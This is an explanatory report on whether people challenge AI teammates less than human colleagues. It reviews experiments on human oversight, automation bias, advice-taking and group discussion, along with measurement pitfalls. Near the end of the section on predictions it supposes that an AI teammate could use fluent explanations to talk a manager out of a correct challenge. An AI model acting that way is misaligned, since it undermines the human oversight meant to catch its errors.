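# Do people challenge AI teammates less than human colleagues?

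## What counts as challenging a teammate?

An AI teammate is an AI system that an organisation presents as a group member with its own role, rather than as a tool that one person operates. AI teammates draft documents, review code and speak in meetings, and some have a name and a place on the organisation chart. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person checks the system's output and can correct or stop it. Oversight only works if people object when something looks wrong. Researchers have begun fairly recently to study whether people object to an AI teammate as readily as to a human colleague. *What's in a Name?* (2026), an article in the journal *Human Factors*, notes that people have adopted the term "teammate" for AI ahead of the evidence.

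In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), managers had to sign off documents that contained built-in errors. Each manager first read that the drafts came from one of three sources, which were Alex, a human subordinate; an AI tool that the manager used; or ALEX-3, an AI system that reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The managers then had 20 minutes to check five documents, which were budgets for finance managers and job descriptions for HR managers. The documents and their errors were the same whichever source the managers read about.

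### Forms of challenge

In this report, challenging a teammate means doing anything that tests or resists their contribution. Suppose a teammate's draft budget counts one conference twice in the travel line. The manager could challenge the draft by asking where the travel figure came from, saying it looks too high, correcting it, sending the whole draft back, or refusing to sign until a second person has looked at it.

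These acts take different amounts of knowledge and effort. A manager who doubts a number can ask about it, but has to know the right number to correct it. A manager can request another review without having read the draft, because somebody else will do the work. Researchers can also miss some challenges, depending on what they measure. If a manager fixes the travel line without saying anything to Alex, a researcher counting objections in conversation would record nothing, while one comparing the document before and after would record a correction.

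Researchers have counted different acts as a challenge. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, measured how far teachers moved a wrong mark towards the right one. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) treats editing as the challenge. Its participants revised a scientific abstract written by a human or an AI, and some knew which. Wiles and colleagues scored the errors that managers flagged and, separately, whether managers asked for another review.

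Across all the managers, the story about the author made no detectable difference to how well they found the errors or how often they asked for another review. But among managers whose firms already list AI systems on their charts, those who read about ALEX-3 found fewer of the errors than those who read about a tool, and asked for another review more often. Whether they challenged ALEX-3 less or more depends on which act counts as a challenge, so two studies that had each measured only one of them would have reported opposite results.

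How often people challenge a teammate also depends on whether money is at stake. Wiles and colleagues found that 98% of their comparison group asked for another review when it was free. That share fell to 45% when the researchers paid a reward to managers who asked after missing more than half the errors and charged a penalty to those who asked after catching most of them.

Trust is also different from challenge, so a study of trust may not show whether people challenge a teammate. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people to imagine that a new data analyst, human or AI, was joining their team. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy (3.75 against 4.02 on a five-point scale) and felt less emotional trust in it, but their choices about how to divide the team's tasks did not differ. The team was hypothetical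 and participants had none of the analyst's work to check, so the result can't show whether they would have let the analyst's mistakes through.

### Two comparisons

The budget case contains two comparisons that people often confuse. Comparing ALEX-3 with Alex tests whether people challenge an AI less than a human colleague in the same role. Comparing ALEX-3 with the tool tests whether people challenge an AI less when somebody calls it a teammate.

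Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that managers catch 50% of the errors in the AI tool's budget, 45% in the AI teammate ALEX-3's and 40% in the human Alex's. The teammate label has then made managers less careful, but they are still more careful with the AI teammate than with the human. An accurate headline could sound like bad or good news for AI teammates, depending on which gap it reported.

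Wiles and colleagues ran all three versions, so their experiment covers both comparisons. Many other experiments cover only one. Georganta and Ulfert, for example, had no tool condition. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes an experiment covering only the second comparison, in which 400 people screened venture capital deals with an AI described as either a "tool" or a "teammate".

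### Why counting challenges misleads

Counting how often people challenge an AI and a human colleague gives a misleading comparison when the two make mistakes at different rates. In an invented example, an AI and a colleague each make 100 proposals, and 10 of the AI's and 30 of the colleague's are wrong. One person checks them all. For both teammates, this person catches 60% of the errors and wrongly disputes 10% of the correct proposals. They therefore challenge the AI 15 times and the colleague 25 times, even though they are equally likely to challenge either one over an error or a correct proposal.

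| | AI | Human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 30 |
| Errors caught (60%) | 6 | 18 |
| Correct proposals | 90 | 70 |
| Correct proposals disputed (10%) | 9 | 7 |
| All challenges | 6 + 9 = 15 | 18 + 7 = 25 |

The checker challenges the colleague 25 times and the AI 15 times, with exactly the same care. In general, if *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *h* the share of errors the checker catches and *f* the share of correct proposals the checker disputes, then

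challenge rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f* = *f* + *e*(*h* − *f*).

With *h* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.1, the challenge rate is 0.1 + 0.5*e*, so the whole gap between 15 and 25 challenges comes from *e*, the teammate's error rate, rather than from the checker's behavior. Equal counts can also mislead. To challenge the AI 25 times while still catching 60% of its errors, the checker would have to dispute 19 of its 90 correct proposals, or 21%, which is about twice the rate for the colleague's correct proposals.

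So it is better to keep the parts separate. The catch rate is the share of a contributor's errors that the checker finds, here 60% for both the AI and the colleague. A false challenge is a challenge to a contribution that was right, and the checker made nine against the AI and seven against the colleague. The four AI errors the checker missed may be cases of overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected.

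Some scores mix these parts together again. The main measure in Wiles and colleagues' experiment is F1, which combines the catch rate (called "recall") with precision, the share of flagged items that really are errors. In the invented example, precision is 6 out of 15 for the AI, or 40%, and 18 out of 25 for the colleague, or 72%. F1 is 0.48 for the AI and 0.65 for the colleague, so the same checker looks sloppier with the AI. This isn't a problem in their experiment, where everyone checked the same documents, but it would be if someone applied F1 to real work by real authors.

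Signal detection theory is the standard way to handle the two rates together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to score people who check AI drafts, for a commercial test they are developing. They point out that a test which scores only the caught errors "rewards suspicion", since a person who disputes everything gets full marks. The theory describes a checker by two numbers. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct work:

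*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false challenge rate),

where *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution. For the invented checker it is 0.25 + 1.28, about 1.53, for both authors. The other number is the criterion, meaning how much doubt it takes before the checker objects.

The criterion makes "equally careful" a slipperier idea than it looks. In the formula that Peh and colleagues give, the best threshold for objecting rises with the odds that a statement is true, and those odds are 9 to 1 for the AI and 7 to 3 for the colleague. Assume that a missed error costs as much as a needless dispute. A checker with a *d*′ of 1.53 who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would then catch about 59% of the colleague's errors and only about 25% of the AI's. A lower catch rate for an AI is therefore no proof of laziness or awe, because it might be what a sensible person does with a more reliable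 source. (In a budget a missed error probably costs far more than an unnecessary question, and that pushes the best threshold back down.)

Overreliance is also hard to measure, because researchers have to determine whether the person could have rejected the wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main rules, each used in ten studies. Under the older rule, a person has overrelied whenever their final decision follows wrong advice. Under a rule that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the person must also have had the right answer first and then switched to the AI's wrong one. Suppose a manager misjudges the travel line and then accepts the same mistake from ALEX-3. The older rule counts this as overreliance. The newer rule does not, with some justification, because reliance can't be inferred when the person's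 first answer already matches the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

The stricter rule needs a first answer to compare with, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected people's own answers before showing them the AI's. Managers, by contrast, rarely draft their own budget before reading the one they are given. The rule also changes the denominator of the percentages. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where human teams answered questions with help from AIs, wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases they had initially answered correctly. That figure is not the share of all the AI's errors that people accepted, so it is not comparable with a catch rate from another study.

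The terminology can also mislead, because papers define the same terms differently. Peh and colleagues use "hit" for a corrected error and "false alarm" for a change to something true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit" for accepting correct advice and "false alarm" for accepting incorrect advice. A high false-alarm rate therefore means too much suspicion in Peh and colleagues' paper but too little in *Beyond AI advice*.

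### Same work, different author

A label experiment removes the error-rate problem. Researchers show every participant the same piece of work, mistakes included, and randomly tell each one that either a human or an AI produced it. Because *e* is then the same for both stated authors, a difference in challenges that is too large to be chance has to come from *h* or *f*, which describe how people respond to the stated author.

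In one of the simplest designs, Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8; for the others only one was, so the fair mark was 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. Each teacher then entered a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off, and one who raised it to 7 when the fair mark was 8 was one point off. This method captures partial corrections that a yes-or-no measure would miss. But because the 5 was always wrong, the experiment can't show how often teachers would challenge a correct mark.

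Even when the work is the same, other details can change with the label. In the prompts that Wiles and colleagues wrote, ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, whereas the manager had only "recently started" using the AI tool and had used it to make the draft themselves. Human Alex had also been on the team for six months, but was a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere. A difference in results between ALEX-3 and the tool could come from the word "employee", from the longer acquaintance, or from the difference between checking one's own work and checking a subordinate's.

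A label experiment can also show that the stated author changed people's behaviour without showing why. Participants already have beliefs about how often machines and people make mistakes, and they act on them. Those beliefs may be sensible, or they may reflect automation bias (following an automated aid instead of checking for oneself) or algorithm aversion (rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person).

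The trade-off is that the design leaves out much of ordinary working life. The Greek teachers' marks had little consequence, since no student received them and the reward for finishing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity. Goulas and colleagues add that their checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, whereas real graders face ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue, which could push them towards the algorithm or away from it. The six months of working with Alex are also just one sentence in a prompt, whereas a real manager would have read half a year of Alex's budgets and might know that Alex tends to make mistakes on travel.

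Neither Alex nor ALEX-3 can reply, whereas a real colleague might explain the figure, take offence, or turn out to be right. If people avoid challenging colleagues for fear of a quarrel, a label experiment will make them look more willing to challenge humans than they are at work, and so exaggerate any tendency to challenge the AI less. Records of real work include the stakes, the history and the conversation, but they usually don't show how many contributions were wrong to begin with. Without that count, a gap like 15 against 25 is hard to interpret.

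## What did earlier research on automation, advice and group discussion find?

Three lines of psychological research that predate AI teammates bear on whether a manager would challenge ALEX-3's budget, and they point to different answers. Research on automation suggests that the manager will check less because a machine is already doing the work. Experiments on advice suggest that whether the manager challenges the budget depends on whether they have seen ALEX-3 make a mistake. Research on group discussion suggests that a manager who knows something is wrong may never bring it up, whoever wrote the budget.

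### Automation: why people stop checking

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what people do when a cockpit computer gets something wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

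The researchers made the aid fail 12 times. Six times it didn't announce an event, and students who missed the event as a result made an error of omission. The other six times it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and following it was an error of commission. The students knew from the start that the map and gauges were always right and the aid was not.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). One student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

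The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But someone who always followed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, so the students' own checking added almost nothing. They caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, and lost nearly all of that gain by making mistakes on about five of the 88 events that the aid had announced correctly.

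The students underrated the aid, which counts against the explanation that they made errors because they trusted it too much. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Errors were more common among students who said that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this result is hard to interpret because a student who spots a wrong instruction will both remember it and avoid following it. (Skitka's summary reports the opposite, that the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the report are negative.)

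A reliable aid also gives people little reason to keep checking. In the simulator, a student who compared every instruction with the gauges would have found a problem about once in 16 instructions. If an aid errs once in 1,000, a person can check all day and find nothing. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people noticed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. Checking a reliable source less can be sensible, as the previous section explained. But the students in the simulator had less excuse, because the right answer was on the same screen and checking took only a glance, though the joystick task competed for their attention.

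Training and experience don't stop people from following wrong automated advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they said afterwards that the warning alone wasn't a good enough reason. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, however experienced they were.

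Aviation Today also connects the simulator results with social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when a group shares a task. On this account, people slack off around a computer that acts as a "team member" much as they do around other people. Automation bias would then be partly a teamwork problem. The student experiment can't confirm this because it compared an automated aid with no help at all. If a human co-pilot had called out the events and got the same 12 wrong, the students might have missed just as many. The experiment shows that people check less when a machine helps them, but not that they check a machine less than they would check a colleague.

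### Advice: following an algorithm until it errs

Research on advice does compare machines with people. Most of it uses the judge-advisor design, in which a participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers measure how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and the person changes their guess to 152. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight they gave the advice is 9/20, or 0.45. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

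In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this design to test whether people respond differently to advice depending on its stated source. They gave 202 people the same photograph and the same advice, 163 pounds, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm label and 0.30 for the human label. At these averages, someone whose first estimate was 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label.

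Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attracted one stranger would be to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction. On average, the researchers guessed that human advice would get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 12 points less.

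The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was nearly perfect, and anyone who resisted it was making a mistake. The experiment therefore measured what the previous section called false challenges, and participants had no real error to catch. People who resist an algorithm's good advice less may or may not also resist its bad advice less, so this result doesn't show that people challenge algorithms less in general.

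People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the person's advice and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about 50% of the way towards the person's advice and 100% towards the algorithm's, so the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

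The word "algorithm" may simply suggest good advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. That 16-point gap is about as large as the 15-point gap between people and algorithm in the photograph experiment, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

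People are less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw how their own forecasts turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

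People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, in all four experiments that varied what people saw. Yet the model was better every time. The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error when the task was predicting students' success, and 90% to 97% more when it was ranking US states by airline passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model beat the human, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. (In one of the four experiments, the drop among people who had seen the model win was too small to rule out chance.)

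Confidence also fell more for the model than for the human. In the first experiment, people who hadn't seen any results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen it perform. People's confidence in themselves fell from 2.70 to 2.47 when they saw their own forecasts go wrong, but that drop could have been chance. One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes how someone with this expectation can take a single error as proof that the system is no good, but blame a person's error on circumstances.

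These results are consistent with Logg and colleagues', although people often cite the two papers as opposites. Logg and colleagues' participants had no information about how the algorithm had performed, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any results, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. This gap suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own judgment.

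Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people dropped a forecaster altogether, not whether they challenged a particular piece of work. A manager can't usually replace ALEX-3 after one bad budget. They might read the next one more carefully and catch more errors, or they might start disputing correct figures. The bonus experiments don't distinguish between these two responses.

### What decides which advice people prefer

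*Not all AI is created equal*, a later meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people, found that people slightly preferred humans to AI on average (*d* = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). The average isn't very informative, because responses varied with the task and with what researchers called the AI. The meta-analysis also attributes part of the resistance to AI to how researchers study it, and describes that resistance as changing quickly.

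The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. A manager who signs a budget has to act on it, so an experiment that only asks people to rate a document might miss some of the resistance an AI colleague would meet.

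Whether people prefer advice from a human or an AI also depends on the topic. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated whose advice they would want on ten topics, from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 62.87. Technology and software was the only topic where people leaned towards AI, at 46.08, and they wanted human advice most on dating and relationships. Yet Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to predictions about romantic attraction when they came from an algorithm than from people. Those participants were using numerical advice to forecast a stranger's feelings, which is very different from asking for help with their own relationships. People's stated preferences may also differ from how they respond to advice they receive.

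The results may also depend on which humans the AI is compared with. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a human had written. They relied more on advice from either ChatGPT or linguistic experts than on advice from other students. An apparent preference for AI over humans could therefore be a preference for anyone who seems to know more than a fellow student. Similarly, ALEX-3 might get less scrutiny than a new recruit but more than the head of accounts.

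The checker's expertise also matters. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. This made them less accurate than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm, because much of that advice was good. People who review work for a living may also give advice little weight, which would help when ALEX-3 is wrong and hurt when it is right.

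Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither aversion to AI nor appreciation of it describes the results well. People sometimes underuse AI that would help them and sometimes rely too much on systems that perform badly. Predicting how people will treat an AI colleague requires knowing the task, who is checking, which mistakes they have seen the AI make, and which human they would otherwise be working with.

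### Group discussion: what people don't bring up

An error can still go uncorrected if the person who spots it doesn't mention it. Stasser and Titus studied a related problem in 1985 with an experiment now known as the hidden profile. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, and divided the information so that no member could tell alone who was best.

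In a simplified version, candidate A has eight strengths and candidate B has four. All four members know B's four strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap between members. Every member therefore sees B ahead by four to two, but if they shared what they know, they would see A ahead by eight to four.

Mostly they didn't. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When Stasser and Titus split it up, only about 18% did. The groups spent much of their time on facts that everyone already had, and simple probability explains part of this. If each member has a chance *p* of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that *n* members know comes up with probability

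1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the candidate they favoured before the discussion. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

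Often only one person at work has the information needed to spot an error. In a budget meeting, for example, perhaps only the person who booked a conference can tell that the travel line counts it twice. The others see a plausible total, so the mistake goes uncorrected unless that person speaks up.

Such facts are more likely to come out when people disagree. Asch showed in the 1950s that people will go along with a unanimous group that is plainly wrong, and from the 1970s Charlan Nemeth studied what happens when one or two people hold out against the rest. Nemeth and Kwan (1987) showed participants strings of letters and told them that either most of the others or only a few had spotted a word by reading backwards. Participants who thought most of the others had done this started reading backwards too, while those who thought only a few had done it tried several directions and found more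 words. Nemeth argued that hearing from a minority makes people think more widely, even when the minority is wrong, because they look for reasons why someone would disagree.

In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile hiring task. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when no member had initially favoured the right candidate.

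The dissent may have to be genuine, however. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one assigned to play devil's advocate. It isn't clear which of the two an AI would resemble if its developer had instructed it to raise objections.

### What this predicts for an AI colleague

The automation experiments suggest that managers will catch fewer of ALEX-3's errors as its record improves. Costs that ALEX-3 leaves out of the budget should be especially hard to catch, because the manager has nothing to look at. The experiments had no human helper for comparison, so the same may be true of a very reliable human.

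The advice experiments suggest that a manager will at first trust ALEX-3 at least as much as they would an ordinary colleague, especially on numbers, but will lose confidence in it faster after seeing it make a mistake. Students in the flight simulator kept following the aid even though it failed 12 times, but they had to notice its failures themselves while operating a joystick, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the right answer after every forecast. People lose confidence in a system only over errors they know about, so a manager who doesn't check ALEX-3's budgets may never see the mistakes that would give them a reason to check.

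Research on groups predicts that many errors will go unmentioned, whether a person or an AI made them, because the one member who could point them out says nothing. It also suggests that an AI could help by disagreeing, as long as people take its disagreement seriously.

None of this research tested an AI that argues back and has a role in the team. The cockpit aid issued prompts and the algorithms supplied numbers, but neither could answer an objection. The groups could argue, but all their members were human. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that even research on human-AI teams has often treated the AI as something that responds predictably to a set task when a person calls on it. When a manager queries the travel line, ALEX-3 can reply with a fluent explanation, which could save the manager from a mistaken challenge if the figure is right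 or talk them out of a good one if it is wrong.

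## Do reviewers correct an AI's mistakes less often than a colleague's?

Reviewers sometimes correct an AI's mistakes less often than a colleague's, but the difference is small in the most informative experiment. In it, the Greek teachers reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. When the mark was too low, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an algorithm had given the mark. When it was too high, the supposed author made no detectable difference. In other experiments that swap a human label for an AI label, people have either challenged the AI less or treated the two alike.

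### How much of the error teachers corrected

Goulas and colleagues randomly varied who had supposedly given the mark of 5 and whether it was too harsh, for work that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved a 2.

The researchers scored each teacher with what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

The gap ignores direction, so if the fair mark is 8, a teacher who gives a 7 and one who gives a 9 both have a gap of 1. The results held when the researchers accounted for direction, and also when they excluded teachers who overshot the fair mark.

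| | Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | Lenient mark (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, colleague's mark | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average gap, algorithm's mark | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Raw difference | +0.200 | −0.117 |
| Adjusted for subject and county | +0.264 | −0.116 |
| Also adjusted for teachers' characteristics | +0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% interval for the last estimate | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

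For harsh marks, the raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14% of the gap that teachers left after a colleague's mark. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from the fully adjusted estimate (0.300 in the results table, 0.302 in the text). The two figures differ because random assignment makes groups similar but not identical. By chance, one group might contain more strict markers or more teachers from a particular county. A regression can adjust for this by comparing similar teachers.

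Comparing teachers of the same subject and county raises the estimate to 0.264. The paper calls this the estimate "without controls", although it already adjusts for subject and county. Also adjusting for gender, age, education, experience and how generously each teacher had marked a practice exercise raises it to 0.300. Such adjustments are standard, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either estimate (p = 0.022 and p = 0.003). But a third of the headline effect comes from the adjustments, so "14% to 22%" describes it more fairly than 22% alone.

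Most of the error that teachers left in the algorithm's marks also remained when a colleague had made it. The teachers could see which answers were right, yet the average gap between their mark and the fair one was still 46% of the original three-point error when it was a colleague's, and 53% when it was the algorithm's. These averages don't show whether every teacher moved the algorithm's mark slightly less or a few more teachers left it at 5. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one researcher's university, describes a lower "likelihood of correction", but the gap doesn't measure how many teachers changed the mark.

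### Deference or strictness?

For lenient marks, the gap was slightly smaller with the algorithm label, but that could easily be chance. The interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed harsh and lenient marks together, they found that the label's effect on the gap differed between the two. They conclude that teachers defer to an algorithm when it is strict but not when it is lenient.

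The numbers also fit the simpler explanation that teachers may mark a little more strictly when they think an algorithm graded the work first. A larger gap mostly means a lower mark when the fair mark is 8, as does a smaller gap when the fair mark is 2. Teachers therefore seem to have given lower marks under the algorithm label in both cases, by about 0.20 points where the first mark was harsh and 0.12 where it was lenient. Deference would have kept their marks closer to 5, which would mean higher marks in the lenient case. The combined analysis doesn't rule out strictness, because a uniform drop in marks would widen the harsh gap and narrow the lenient one.

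The lenient estimate is too imprecise to show which explanation is right. If teachers defer to the algorithm, they will miss more of its errors than of a colleague's. If they instead mark more strictly, they will miss more of its harsh errors but catch more of its lenient ones.

The public plan for the experiment doesn't resolve this question. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) describes a plan to split 600 teachers into two groups, one with a human first grader and one with an AI, and measure how close the teachers' marks came to the first grader's. The public part of the entry doesn't mention separate harsh and lenient cases. Averaged over the two cases, the raw gap was only about 0.04 points larger with the algorithm label, so the finding depends on looking at the harsh and lenient cases separately.

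### Why leave a mark alone if the grader seems worse?

After marking, the teachers rated the initial grader from −5 to +5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and whether they understood the reasons for the mark. They rated the algorithm about two points below the colleague on most of these scales in the lenient case, and the gap was smaller in the harsh case. On average, they were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all (−1.03 on the same scale). Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

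Goulas and colleagues tried to explain this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. Here, one possible step is the teacher's opinion of the grader's ability. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is how much the algorithm label changes the ability rating, and *b* is how much the gap changes with each extra point of ability, among teachers who saw the same label. If the label raised ability ratings by one point and each point added 0.2 to the gap, the indirect effect would be 0.2. Whatever remains of the label's effect is the direct effect.

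For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 through ability and 0.143 through responsibility. The paper gives these as 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.300. The other three ratings had no clear role. The shares add up to 120% because the researchers calculated each one separately and the ratings overlap, since a teacher who thinks a grader able will often think it responsible too. (The direct and indirect effects actually add up to about 0.34, which would make the shares roughly 64% and 42%.)

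According to the paper's interpretation, teachers left the harsh algorithm's mark alone because they saw the algorithm as more competent than a harsh colleague. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower in both cases. If that's right, *a* is negative, and *a* × *b* can only be positive if *b* is negative too. Teachers who thought better of the grader would then have corrected the harsh mark more, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds could have changed the sign of *a*, but this is unlikely because the label was assigned at random.

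Generosity alone could make *b* negative. Some people give high scores to students and graders alike. A generous teacher moves a harsh 5 up towards 8, which shrinks the gap, but is reluctant to lower a lenient 5 to 2, which leaves it wide. In the lenient case, higher ratings did go with larger gaps. Goulas and colleagues adjusted for generosity, but they measured it with a single practice exercise, which probably captures only part of it.

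The order of the questions creates another problem. Teachers gave their mark before they rated the grader, so that the ratings couldn't influence the mark. But as the website Silicon Canals points out, accepting the grader's mark could itself lead teachers to rate the grader more highly.

Megalokonomou offers a broader explanation in the Monash article: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile similarly found that people thought writers of negative book reviews were more intelligent than writers of positive ones. But the Greek ratings don't fit Megalokonomou's explanation very well. Teachers rated the algorithm about the same whether its mark was harsh or lenient, while they rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one.

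A teacher who thinks a colleague has marked a student unfairly may be especially keen to correct the mark. If so, the result reflects how teachers treat harsh colleagues as much as how they treat AI. Showing some teachers the same exercise without a mark would have helped to separate these effects.

### Who corrected the algorithm least

The algorithm label had its largest measured effect on humanities teachers, widening their gap for harsh marks by 0.53 points. The effect was also clear among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49), teachers under 51 (0.46) and teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). It was small and could have been chance among science and maths teachers, teachers aged 51 or over, and those with less education or lower self-rated technological literacy.

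Megalokonomou goes further than the evidence in concluding that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. An effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another even if the groups don't really differ, and some of the confidence intervals overlap, which is noted in the paper as a reason for caution. The median rating for technological literacy was 4 out of 5, so the "low" group probably includes many teachers who consider themselves good with technology.

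Each teacher reviewed only one of these marks, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and no real pupil's grade depended on it. Teachers couldn't learn how the algorithm marked other work. After a term of using it, they might have noticed that it was often harsh and corrected it more, or they might have stopped checking altogether. The algorithm also had no name or role in the school, which makes it more like a tool than a teammate such as ALEX-3.

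The same team (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) has registered a follow-up study, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, that includes good advice as well as bad. They plan to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell the two apart.

### The same swap in other tasks

An experiment in which people worked with an AI rather than grading it also found that they challenged it less than a human. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate*, paired people with an AI that was either good or bad at the task, and told some of them it was human. People accepted its decisions less often when they believed it was human. The research group's web summary, also called *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, describes the same pattern in two tasks, solving chess puzzles and designing trusses (frameworks of bars that support bridges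 and roofs).

As in Greece, people's opinions didn't match their behaviour. Participants accepted fewer decisions from a partner they thought was human, yet they rated the poor partner as more competent and helpful when they thought it was human. The label made no significant difference to how well the pair performed. Accepting more decisions can help or hurt performance, depending on whether they are right, and the count of acceptances doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones. The experiment shows that people challenged the AI less, but not that they caught fewer of its errors.

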